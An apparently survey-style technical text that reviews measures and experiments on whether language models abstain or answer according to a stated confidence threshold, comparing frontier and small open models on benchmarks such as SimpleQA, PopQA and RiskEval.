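A reversal can result from chance as well as from a change of belief. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an answer one time and an abstention another. A model that answered or abstained at random with equal probability would show reversals on 25% of questions with two thresholds and on 81% with five, so the share of questions with reversals is not comparable between audits that use different numbers of thresholds. Moon's main tests avoid this randomness by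 always taking the most likely next token. In a separate check on 100 questions, Moon drew five random replies to each at *t* = 0.75. The released version of OLMo 3 either answered all five times or abstained all five times on 45% of the questions, compared with 82% for OLMo 2. An auditor who cannot turn off the randomness should ask each question several times at each threshold and compare how often the model answers.

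A fitted curve can also summarize how a model responds to the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* models the probability of abstaining as a logistic function of the stated threshold, the model's separately measured confidence and the difficulty of the question. The fit gives an indifference point for each question, the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. If the model follows the rule, this point equals its confidence. If the point is always 20 percentage points below its confidence, the model is too cautious. If the point barely changes with confidence, the model is hardly using its confidence to decide. Unlike the other measures in this part of the audit, this one requires confidence to be measured outside the grid.

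Wu, Liu and colleagues compress the whole range of thresholds into one number, the signal-to-noise gain. Let Acc(*t*) be the share of all questions answered correctly at threshold *t*, and Hal(*t*) the share answered wrongly. The gain is

log { [∫ Acc(*t*) d*t* / ∫ Hal(*t*) d*t*] / [Acc(0)/Hal(0)] },

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. It compares the ratio of correct to wrong answers over all thresholds with the ratio when the model has to answer everything. A model that ignores the threshold has a gain of 0.

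In the example, the ratio of correct to wrong answers at *t* = 0 is 69.5 to 30.5, or about 2.3. A model that makes the best choice at every threshold averages 56.7 correct and 12.8 wrong answers, a ratio of 4.4. Its gain is 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that answers everything at *t* = 0 but only its best 50 questions at any higher threshold, even 0.01, has a ratio of 19 and a gain of 2.12. That gain is more than three times as high, although the model needlessly declines many questions at low thresholds. The gain measures errors per correct answer, so withholding correct answers does not lower it as long as the ratio improves. This model would fail the condition on withheld questions at *t* = 0.3, because it would have got 44% of them right.

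### Comparing the choices with another signal

The auditor can compare the model's choices to answer or abstain with choices based on another signal, such as P(True), though the grid does not show the best choices the model could have made. The comparison is fairest when both methods decline the same number of questions. Otherwise, one may look more accurate only because it answers fewer.

Moon calls the resulting measure selection regret. If the model abstains on 20 questions, the auditor finds the 20 questions with the lowest P(True) and counts the correct forced answers in both sets. If there are 8 in the set the model abstained on and 3 in the set with the lowest P(True), the regret is (8 − 3)/20, or 0.25. A positive value means that the model had information about its errors that it did not fully use when it chose which questions to answer.

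Selection regret does not account for the threshold, so a model that declines the same 20 questions at every threshold can have zero regret if those 20 have the lowest P(True). Regret can also be zero because P(True) is as poor a guide as the model's own choices.

Some studies evaluate how well a method ranks questions by confidence. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered questions as the method answers a larger share of questions, starting with those it is most confident about. A confidence signal produces a full curve, but a model's own decisions at one stated threshold produce only a single point. The area also measures only discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Halving every confidence value leaves the curve unchanged,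 although an external threshold of 0.5 would then reject every answer.

RiskEval compares a model's choices with its stated confidence. Its first measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the two match, meaning that the model answers when its confidence is at or above the threshold and abstains when it is below. Its second measure, normalized regret, also accounts for how far the confidence is from the threshold. The regret is 0 when the choice matches the confidence and |*c* − *t*| when it does not, where *c* is the stated confidence and *t* is the threshold.

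Suppose a model states 70% confidence and answers at *t* = 0.9, where the penalty *L* for a wrong answer is 9. Its stated confidence implies an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 = 2 points. Wang and colleagues divide this loss by 1 + *L* = 10 to get a normalized regret of 0.2. This keeps the largest penalties from dominating comparisons across thresholds.

Both measures use the model's stated confidence without testing whether it is accurate. A model that always answers and always reports 99% confidence has perfect consistency and zero regret at *t* = 0.9, even if all its answers are wrong. Moon found a similar pattern in Tulu 3, an open model whose choices matched its stated confidence on about 96% of questions because it nearly always answered and nearly always reported high confidence.

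Moon therefore also uses a contrast, which is the share of questions the model answers when its stated confidence is above *t* minus the share it answers when its stated confidence is below *t*. The contrast is 1 for a model that always acts on its stated confidence and 0 for one whose choices are unrelated to it. Moon required at least 20 questions on each side of the threshold, and two of the 12 model versions in the main test had too few low-confidence replies to meet this minimum.

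Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not be its real estimate. If its choices don't match its stated confidence, the model may have failed to act on its real estimate, or it may have reported that estimate inaccurately.

### Scores that average over thresholds

The simplest way to summarize a model's own choices is to average its scores over the tested thresholds. Terven and colleagues first average the scores within each question, because replies to the same question are related. They then estimate statistical uncertainty by resampling the questions 10,000 times and measuring how much the overall average varies. When they compare two methods, they use the same resampled questions for both.

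They also warn against pooling replies across thresholds before checking accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at *t* = 0.5 with 80% accuracy, and 20 of them at *t* = 0.9 with 85% accuracy. Its pooled accuracy of 81% is above the average threshold of 70%, but at *t* = 0.9 it has 17 correct answers and 3 errors, and scores −10.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's score over every threshold from 0 to 1, using the model's stated confidence. The resulting Behavioral Alignment Score is the Brier-log hybrid from the previous section. Two models can have the same calibration error, or the same area under the risk–coverage curve, and very different Behavioral Alignment Scores because one makes a few errors with extreme confidence. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 11.7% of the time and scored −5.06. Rejecting every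 answer with an external threshold would have scored 0.

This sensitivity is also a weakness. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer given with near-certainty can dominate the total. An error at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so evaluators have to cap the confidence, and their choice of cap can determine the result. For example, a model that is right 12% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores about −3.1 with a cap of 99% and −7.1 with a cap of 99.99%.

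The Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that someone else applies the threshold to a model's stated confidence, so despite its name, it does not test the model's own choices. Wu, Liu and colleagues make the same assumption in their main experiments, where they calculate the signal-to-noise gain and the two accuracy conditions from stated confidence. Those three measures would work equally well on a model's own answers and abstentions, but the Behavioral Alignment Score would have to be replaced by an average over the tested thresholds.

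### Three requirements and what to report

Moon sets out three requirements for a model to benefit from following a stated threshold, and matches each to something an evaluation can report.

Answers and abstentions can measure a model's confidence only if the model treats abstention as an available reply. The abstention rate is the evidence for this. If the model almost never abstains, it may not be treating "I don't know" as acceptable, and its choices are then weak evidence of its confidence. A high abstention rate shows only that the model treats abstention as available, because an instruction that names the abstention reply could produce a high rate at any confidence threshold.

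The model must also apply the threshold to a probability of being correct. An evaluation should report how coverage changes with *t* and how often reversals occur on individual questions. Moon adds a direct test that gives the model a probability, so it doesn't need to estimate one. The prompt shows a question and a candidate answer, states the probability that the answer is correct, gives the scoring rule, and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer when *t* is 0.5 and abstain when *t* is 0.9.

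Moon measures how much the probability of giving the answer falls when *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. For stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, the right choice changes, so the fall should be large. For 20%, 40% and 95%, the right choice stays the same, so there should be no fall. The measure is the average fall in the first group minus the average fall in the second. It is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. A model that uses the right thresholds can still score low if its probability of answering rises gradually around them instead of jumping. Moon calculates a value of 0.22 for one gradual response and 0.05 for a flatter one. The candidate is also the model's own earlier answer, so some models partly rely on their own opinion of it rather than the probability stated in the prompt.

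Finally, the model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being correct and act on it when deciding whether to answer. Selection regret at matched coverage tests this by measuring how well the model chooses which questions to answer, given how many it answers.

Moon recommends reporting all three because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Two of the models tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, but when they had to judge their own answers, they abstained about as often whatever the threshold was.

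### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Every measure depends on the grades, and abstentions can be hard to identify. Moon's main grader, a language model from the Qwen family, used the template from OpenAI's SimpleQA test and counted a reply as an abstention if it did not attempt an answer. A simpler method searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". With the rule stated at *t* = 0.75, both methods identified the same 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the grader alone identified another 7.7%. A reply in this second group might, for instance, discuss a person's career at length without giving the requested birthday. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were of this kind, so the phrase search found almost none of them.

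The choice of method can change a score substantially. For the released OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75, the score was −0.23 with the grader's coding and −0.54 with a measure based on the phrase rule. Most of the gap came from 143 of 1,000 replies, which the grader coded as abstentions and the phrase rule counted as answers. The model's forced answers to those questions were right only 18% of the time, so each reply lost about 2.3 points on average under the phrase rule.

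Moon checked the graders against 240 randomly chosen replies that a person and a second language model had labelled. The main grader agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of replies, another language model on 95.4%, and the phrase rule, combined with text matching for correct answers, on 83.8%. These results favor language models as graders, but even small error rates matter when penalties are high. At *t* = 0.9, marking an abstention as a wrong answer lowers the score for that reply by 9 points, and marking a correct answer as wrong lowers it by 10. If a grader marks abstentions as wrong answers in 1% of all replies, the average score falls by 0.09.

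Terven and colleagues compare answers with a list of accepted wordings. This can reject correct answers that are phrased unexpectedly. They had people review part of the results, and their main finding on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, still held.

Scoring also requires a rule for unfinished replies. Moon limited most replies to 256 tokens, and the released OLMo 3 reached the limit on 11.2% of questions at *t* = 0.75. Its score was −0.14 if all the unfinished replies counted as abstentions and −0.48 if they all counted as errors. An intermediate version of SmolLM3 scored +0.16, apparently better than always abstaining, but 99% of its replies had reached the limit and the grader had marked many of them as abstentions. Its abstention rate did not change with the threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* avoids the problem by comparing methods only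 on questions where all of them gave valid replies. However, this excludes failures to produce a valid reply, which users would still encounter.

### Changing answers and small samples

Forced answers only approximate what a model withheld, because the answer it gives at *t* = 0 may differ from the one it would have given at *t* = 0.75. Moon's average selection regret against P(True) was 0.068 when Moon used the forced answers to determine correctness. It fell to 0.013 when Moon kept only questions whose answers matched between the forced prompt and a prompt with no scoring rule, and rose to 0.148 when Moon graded each answer given at the stated threshold on its own. The regret was positive under all three methods, but its size depended heavily on the method.

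Telling whether an answer has changed is difficult. The released OLMo 3 never gave exactly the same text at *t* = 0.75 as in its forced answer, although many replies may have meant the same thing. An auditor should therefore compare answers by meaning rather than wording.

High thresholds also leave few answers to examine. In one of Moon's tests with 500 questions, an external threshold of 0.9 on recalibrated P(True) let through only 4%, or about 20 answers per model. With 20 answers, the difference between 80% and 90% accuracy is two answers. Moon calculated that changing the grades of about three replies per model would erase the difference between this method and prompts that offered "I abstain" as a reply.

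Larger question sets would help, but they may need to be very large. If a model's true accuracy on the questions it answers is 90%, an auditor needs about 225 answers to measure it with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the model answers only 4% of questions, getting that many answers takes more than 5,600 questions.

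## Do models abstain more when the stated threshold rises?

Four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at high thresholds they still made so many errors that they would have scored better by declining every question. Raising the threshold barely changed how often a set of small open models abstained, but adding one line to the prompt changed it greatly.

### Four frontier models

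In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models for their *Nature* article on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all with default settings. The researchers first asked the questions alone. They then added an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct was below *t*, and a note that an abstention would earn *t* points. They used thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, as well as *t* = 0, for which the instruction was never to abstain.

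It is unclear whether the study used GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The article lists GPT-5, but the guide to rerunning the study, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2, although both give the same total cost of $2,778.56.

The table shows the scores under the penalty scheme, in points per question. Moon reprints the scores for the two highest thresholds. The first and last columns are calculated from the published scores.

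| Model | Declined with no rubric | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 | Highest possible selective accuracy at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 74% |

Abstention rose with the threshold, but every model scored below 0 at 0.75 and 0.9, which is worse than always abstaining.

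The last column shows how far the models were from following the instruction. When told to guess, GPT-5 got 50% of the questions right, and it presumably got no more right when it was free to abstain. Each error at *t* = 0.9 loses 9 points, so a score of −1.34 with 50% correct means that about 20% of its replies were wrong. It would then have answered about 70% of the questions and been right on 71% of those. If it got fewer than 50% of all the questions right, the same score implies a lower accuracy on the ones it answered. A model that followed the rule with good confidence estimates would have been right on more than 90% of the questions it answered.

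Abstaining improved both models' scores at *t* = 0.9. GPT-5 would have scored −4.00 if it had answered every question with 50% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro gained much less. It scored −1.50, and would have scored −1.90 if it had answered every question with 71% accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether stating the scoring rule makes a method for reducing hallucinations look better. In this method, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. With no rubric, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9% of questions, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rubric stated, the method raised the score of every model at every penalty. (At *t* = 0, where abstaining earns nothing, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

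At *t* = 0.5, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 using only GPT-5's own replies. The model had been answering questions on which its second attempt disagreed with its first, and it would have scored higher by declining many of them.

### Abstaining by default and abstaining on instruction

A model's abstention rate without instructions is a poor guide to whether it can follow a threshold. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, its abstentions on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question in both conditions, getting 76.8% wrong without the instruction and 79.3% wrong with it.

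By default, GPT-5-mini answered too many questions for even a moderate threshold. It declined almost two thirds of them, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong, so only 43% of its answers were correct. At *t* = 0.5, those same replies would have scored −0.05, slightly worse than always abstaining.

Default abstention rates also depend on the details of the test. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini on 1%, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which Kalai and colleagues quote in their 2025 summary. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that, with no threshold stated, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

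The fall from 63.2% to 1.5% shows that GPT-5-mini obeys an instruction not to abstain. But a model can follow that instruction without estimating any probability, whereas to apply a threshold of 0.75 it must estimate its chance of being correct and compare that with the threshold. The step from *t* = 0 to *t* = 0.5 therefore both gives the model a number and removes the instruction to guess. Steps between 0.5 and 0.9 are better evidence of how models respond to the threshold, since only the number changes.

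Some evaluations deliberately remove a model's default tendency to abstain. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, with a prompt that calls the test a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers (Epoch AI, *SimpleQA Verified*). The resulting accuracy figures are easier to compare, but they don't show when a model would choose to abstain.

### Twelve small models and one added line

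Moon designed a study to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the words around it. The main test used 12 model versions, three each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three versions of each model were one trained on example replies, one trained further on preferences between replies, and the released version. The 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. The comparison of wordings used 500 of them.

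Moon gave the models Kalai and colleagues' instruction both in its original form and with the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Moon tested each form at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and also asked the questions with no scoring rule. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, and includes some of the larger models that Moon tested separately.

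| Model | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B, released | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 67 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
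| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At *t* = 0.75, the added line raised average abstention in the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). The change for individual versions ranged from −5.8 to +2.4 points. Without the line, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it.

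All of the rise in average abstention came with the first mention of a scoring rule, and abstention then fell slightly as the stated threshold went up. An evaluator who compared only "no rule" (4% abstention) with *t* = 0.9 (19%) could mistake the rise for a response to the threshold.

Models also sometimes declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one. With the original instruction and five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, the share of questions with such a reversal ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across the 12 versions and averaged 13.5%.

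The released OLMo 3 had the highest share. The OLMo 2 versions had the lowest, at 2.5% or less, but they abstained on only about one question in twenty, which left few chances for a reversal. The added line reduced the share to between 0.2% and 7.6%, but there were again few chances for a reversal, because the line made most models abstain on nearly everything and this comparison covered only three thresholds.

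Rewording the instruction affected abstention more than changing the threshold did. Every row below except the second to last has a stated or implied threshold of 0.75, so a model following the rule would abstain equally often in those rows.

| Instruction | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Original, after a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
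| Original | 20% |
| Errors lose 3 points, correct answers earn 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Below 75%, reply "I don't know", which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| Say "I don't know" if you do not know (no threshold) | 55% |
| Original, with the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line both names a reply for abstaining and rules out longer replies, and Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects. Still, asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while plain permission to say "I don't know" raised it without limiting length. This suggests that naming the reply, rather than limiting length, makes models abstain more. The permission line also produced more abstention than most of the instructions that gave a threshold.

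### Can the models apply a threshold at all?

Models may ignore the threshold for reasons other than lacking a good estimate to compare it with. Moon's direct test provides a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, yet the 12 versions averaged only 0.037, where 1 means following the rule exactly.

The released OLMo 3 did somewhat better, at 0.093. At a threshold of 0.5, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was 55%, which is nearly right. At a threshold of 0.9, this 50/50 point rose only to 68%, so the model tended to give answers that the prompt described as 80% likely to be correct.

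The models did better when the prompt left out the question and the candidate answer and said only that they had an answer to a quiz question. The average rose to 0.18, and the three versions of Tulu 3 scored between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with about 0.05 or less when the prompt included a real question. They seem to have had some ability to compare a probability with a threshold, but used it less when the prompt included an actual answer. Part of the reason may be that Tulu 3's own assessment of the answer affected its decisions about as much as the probability in the prompt did.

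### Rewards and penalties

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied the reward for abstaining separately from the penalty for an error. Their most detailed results are for GPT-5 mini on 14,267 PopQA questions, though their appendix lists this model under GPT-5.5's identifier, so the exact version is uncertain. They stated the points in the prompt and asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1. Whenever the model answered "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, which they graded separately.

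If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *β* and an abstention earns *γ*, then answering has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*)*β*. This is greater than *γ* when

*q* > (*β* + *γ*)/(1 + *β*).

Each pair of payoffs therefore implies a threshold that the prompt did not state. The table lists the results for several pairs, with an unstated reward counted as 0.

| Error penalty (*β*) | Abstention reward (*γ*) | Implied threshold | Coverage |
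|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not stated | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | Not stated | 0.5 | 85% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

Adding the penalty alone raised the implied threshold from 0 to 0.5 but lowered coverage by only 3 percentage points. With the penalty in place, adding a reward of 0.2 for abstaining raised the threshold only to 0.6 but lowered coverage by 16 points. Increasing that reward to 0.8 raised the threshold to 0.9 but lowered coverage by only another 4 points. GPT-5 mini even answered more questions at an implied threshold of 0.5 than at 0.2, because only the prompt with the 0.2 threshold offered a reward for abstaining.

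More extreme payoffs had similar effects. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 while keeping the reward for abstaining at 0.4. This raised the implied threshold from 0.7 to over 0.99, but coverage stayed at 69%. They also tried a reward of 40 points for abstaining, with a correct answer still worth 1. Abstaining then always scored higher than answering, yet the error rates they report imply that the model answered about 43% of the questions.

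Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining affects whether models answer far more than the penalty for an error does. In Moon's results, raising the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' instruction had almost no effect, even though that threshold is itself a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that the two findings are compatible if models respond mainly to whether abstaining earns any points, and much less to how many. The table supports this explanation, though the results for the 40-point reward show that a large enough amount does have some effect.

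It may also help explain why Wang and colleagues, whose RiskEval prompts state only a penalty, found that abstention hardly changed as the penalty grew.

Prompt changes that kept the implied threshold the same affected coverage at least as much as raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8. Multiplying every payoff by 10 lowered coverage from 69% to 64%. Adding five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, lowered it from 69% to 56%. Keeping the principles but no longer asking the model for its confidence lowered it to 25%. A difference in coverage of a few points between two thresholds is therefore weak evidence that a model is using the threshold, unless an evaluator has also measured how much coverage changes when only the wording changes.

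The payoffs did improve GPT-5 mini's choice of which questions to answer. With a penalty of 1 and no reward for abstaining, it withheld 25% of its wrong answers. Adding a reward of 0.4 for abstaining raised that to 48%, while the share of its correct answers that it gave fell only from 96% to 90%. So GPT-5 mini had useful information about its own errors and used more of it when abstaining earned points, but it did not use the payoffs to set the right cut-off.

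### Why might frontier and small models differ?

Differences in wording do not explain the contrast on their own. Moon gave the four released small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, using the same instructions as Kalai and colleagues, and found no detectable increase in abstention for any of them as the threshold rose. OLMo 3 declined 88% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75 and 86% at 0.9. The other three declined between 11% and 24% at 0.75, and their rates changed by at most 3 percentage points at 0.9.

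The difference between rewards and penalties does not explain it either, at least for the frontier models. When Kalai and colleagues stated penalties instead of rewards in a small additional test, the models seemed to perform similarly.

A lack of room to abstain more could explain at most part of the small models' results. When the prompt included the "I abstain" line, their average abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, but without the line it was 24% and still didn't rise. Four of the other models that Moon tested had plenty of room even with the line, abstaining on between 38% and 66% of questions, yet raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

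Size has more support as an explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models were no more responsive to the threshold than the 7-billion-parameter models from the same families. Larger models did respond more when the prompt supplied the probability. On that test, OLMo 2 scored 0.006 with 7 billion parameters and 0.25 with 32 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.15 with 8 billion and 0.46 with 14 billion. Larger models may therefore be better at applying the rule, but at the sizes Moon tested this did not carry over to decisions about their own answers. Training can also make a small model respond to the threshold. After Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose.

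OLMo 2 32B scored well even though it did not abstain more at higher thresholds. With the original instruction, it scored +0.33 at *t* = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining, but its abstention rate was slightly lower at 0.9 than at 0.5. In Kalai and colleagues' test, the frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose but had negative scores. The two tests used different questions, and SimpleQA is much harder, so their scores are not comparable.

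The four frontier models also reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. Most of Moon's models replied directly. Moon tested a reasoning model, OLMo 3 Think, on 100 questions, and its abstention rate rose from 35% at a threshold of 0.75 to 38% at 0.9. But these figures include replies that ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, which made up 17% and 22% of all replies. Without them, the rate was 18% at 0.75 and 16% at 0.9. A test of 100 questions could have missed a moderate effect of reasoning. Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with minimum reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning matters either. A direct test would run one frontier model on the same questions at different reasoning levels.

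The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. The frontier models' scores don't show how much of their abstention came with the first mention of a threshold and how much came as it rose from 0.5 to 0.9. If Grok 4 had given the same replies at all three thresholds, with 40% correct, 18% wrong and 42% abstentions, it would have scored 0.22, −0.14 and −1.22, each within 0.03 of its actual score. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention did rise, but the scores are compatible with anything from a small rise to a large one. According to Moon's summary of other work, large models do respond to the threshold but are far from following the rule. GPT-4o, for example, abstained more as the threshold rose but already declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

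No published test seems to vary the stated threshold for frontier models released since mid-2026, although developers' own reports may contain one. The closest evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which asked models from six laboratories, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to state their confidence from 0 to 100. None abstained, and 120 of their 167 wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. But the scoring gave no credit for abstaining, so the models had no reason to do so. It is still unknown whether they would decline more questions at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.5.

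## Do a model's choices follow the confidence it puts into words?

Language models' choices follow their stated confidence only loosely. In the RiskEval test, ten models kept answering most questions as the penalty for an error rose to 100 points, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. This could mean that the models can detect their likely errors but don't use that information when choosing whether to answer. Some evidence supports this explanation, but in other cases the stated confidence was badly wrong, and one model did slightly better by ignoring it.

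### Ten models and penalties up to 100

Wang and colleagues ran RiskEval on ten models. These included smaller commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, all of the graduate-level multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 128 of the very hard questions that experts in many fields wrote for Humanity's Last Exam.

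The prompts stated only the penalty for an error, which the researchers raised as high as 100. A model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and more than 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

The paper describes two types of prompt, one that asks only for a decision and one that also asks for a confidence. But both prompts in its appendix ask for a numerical confidence, and only one tells the model to use that confidence when it decides.

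As the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models abstained about as often as before, and their average stated confidence barely changed. The steady confidence is reasonable, since a larger penalty does not make an answer less likely to be correct. But the models should have abstained more often, at least on the two harder datasets, where they got many questions wrong.

At low penalties, the choices mostly matched the stated confidence, because a model should then answer even if it is fairly unsure. At penalties of 10 and above, they often did not. The table shows results for seven of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at those higher penalties. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the choice matched the stated confidence. The last column gives the average distance between the stated confidence and the threshold for mismatches, calculated by dividing the published regret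 by the share of mismatches.

| Model | Policy consistency | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Average distance when mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.619 | 85% | 0.73 | 31 points |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.492 | 94% | 0.82 | 5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.403 | 89% | 0.50 | 14 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.256 | 67% | 0.58 | 21 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.192 | 51% | 0.48 | 46 points |
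| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.148 | 91% | 0.84 | 7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.119 | 76% | 0.47 | 20 points |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent of the ten models, but a model can also be consistent by answering nearly everything with high stated confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think was the least consistent, partly because its stated confidence was more realistic. It had the smallest calibration error, and its lower stated confidence meant it had to abstain on some questions to be consistent, but it rarely did.

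Consistency also depends on where a model's usual stated confidence falls relative to the threshold for answering. GPT-4.1-mini's choices disagreed with its stated confidence on 85% of questions, but only by 7 percentage points on average. A model that always answers and always states 95% confidence would be consistent on every question at a penalty of 10 but on none at a penalty of 100.

Wang and colleagues report that the models almost never abstained, but GPT-5-mini looks like a partial exception. Its average score at these penalties, divided by 1 + *L*, was −0.54. If it had answered every question, it would have needed to get between 37% and 45% of them right to earn that score. But its accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was only 27%. So it must have abstained on a fair number of questions, and those abstentions probably account for much of its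 consistency.

The researchers also told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough. This hardly changed abstention, stated confidence or consistency. The researchers conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which simple prompting cannot easily override.

The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The added instruction does not specify how much confidence is "enough", so a model that considers 70% sufficient could follow it and still answer. Both prompts also include "Provide your best answer in your own words", which conflicts with abstaining. They also put the answer before the confidence, so a model that replies directly may have committed to an answer before it writes a number.

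### Do the models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Wang and colleagues argue that models often estimate their own uncertainty well but fail to use those estimates to make good choices. Their argument depends on how accurate the stated confidence is, which differed greatly between the three datasets.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Qwen3-Next-Thinking, for example, stated an average confidence of 94%, but only about 12% of its answers were right. If it had acted on that confidence, it would still have answered many questions wrongly. Confidence values that are far too high can still help to rank answers, and applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards raised every model's score on this exam.

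GPQA Diamond provides better evidence for the claim. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 67.5%, with a calibration error of only 0.09. Its choices matched its stated confidence on 0.5% of the questions, because it kept answering when that confidence was too low to justify an answer. With a penalty of 10, an answer that has a 67.5% chance of being right loses about 2.6 points on average. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think were similarly well calibrated and had a consistency of 0.16.

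On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was too low. It averaged 81% on these easy problems, but the model got about 97% of them right. At high penalties, the model's choices matched its stated confidence only 2% of the time, yet its average score was slightly positive and a little higher than if it had followed that confidence. Answering was usually a better choice than the stated confidence implied.

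The meaning of low consistency therefore depends on the dataset. It shows that the model failed to use good information only if the model's stated confidence is accurate on that dataset. Even then, the model may have based its choice on a different estimate from the one it stated.

### Posing the decision separately

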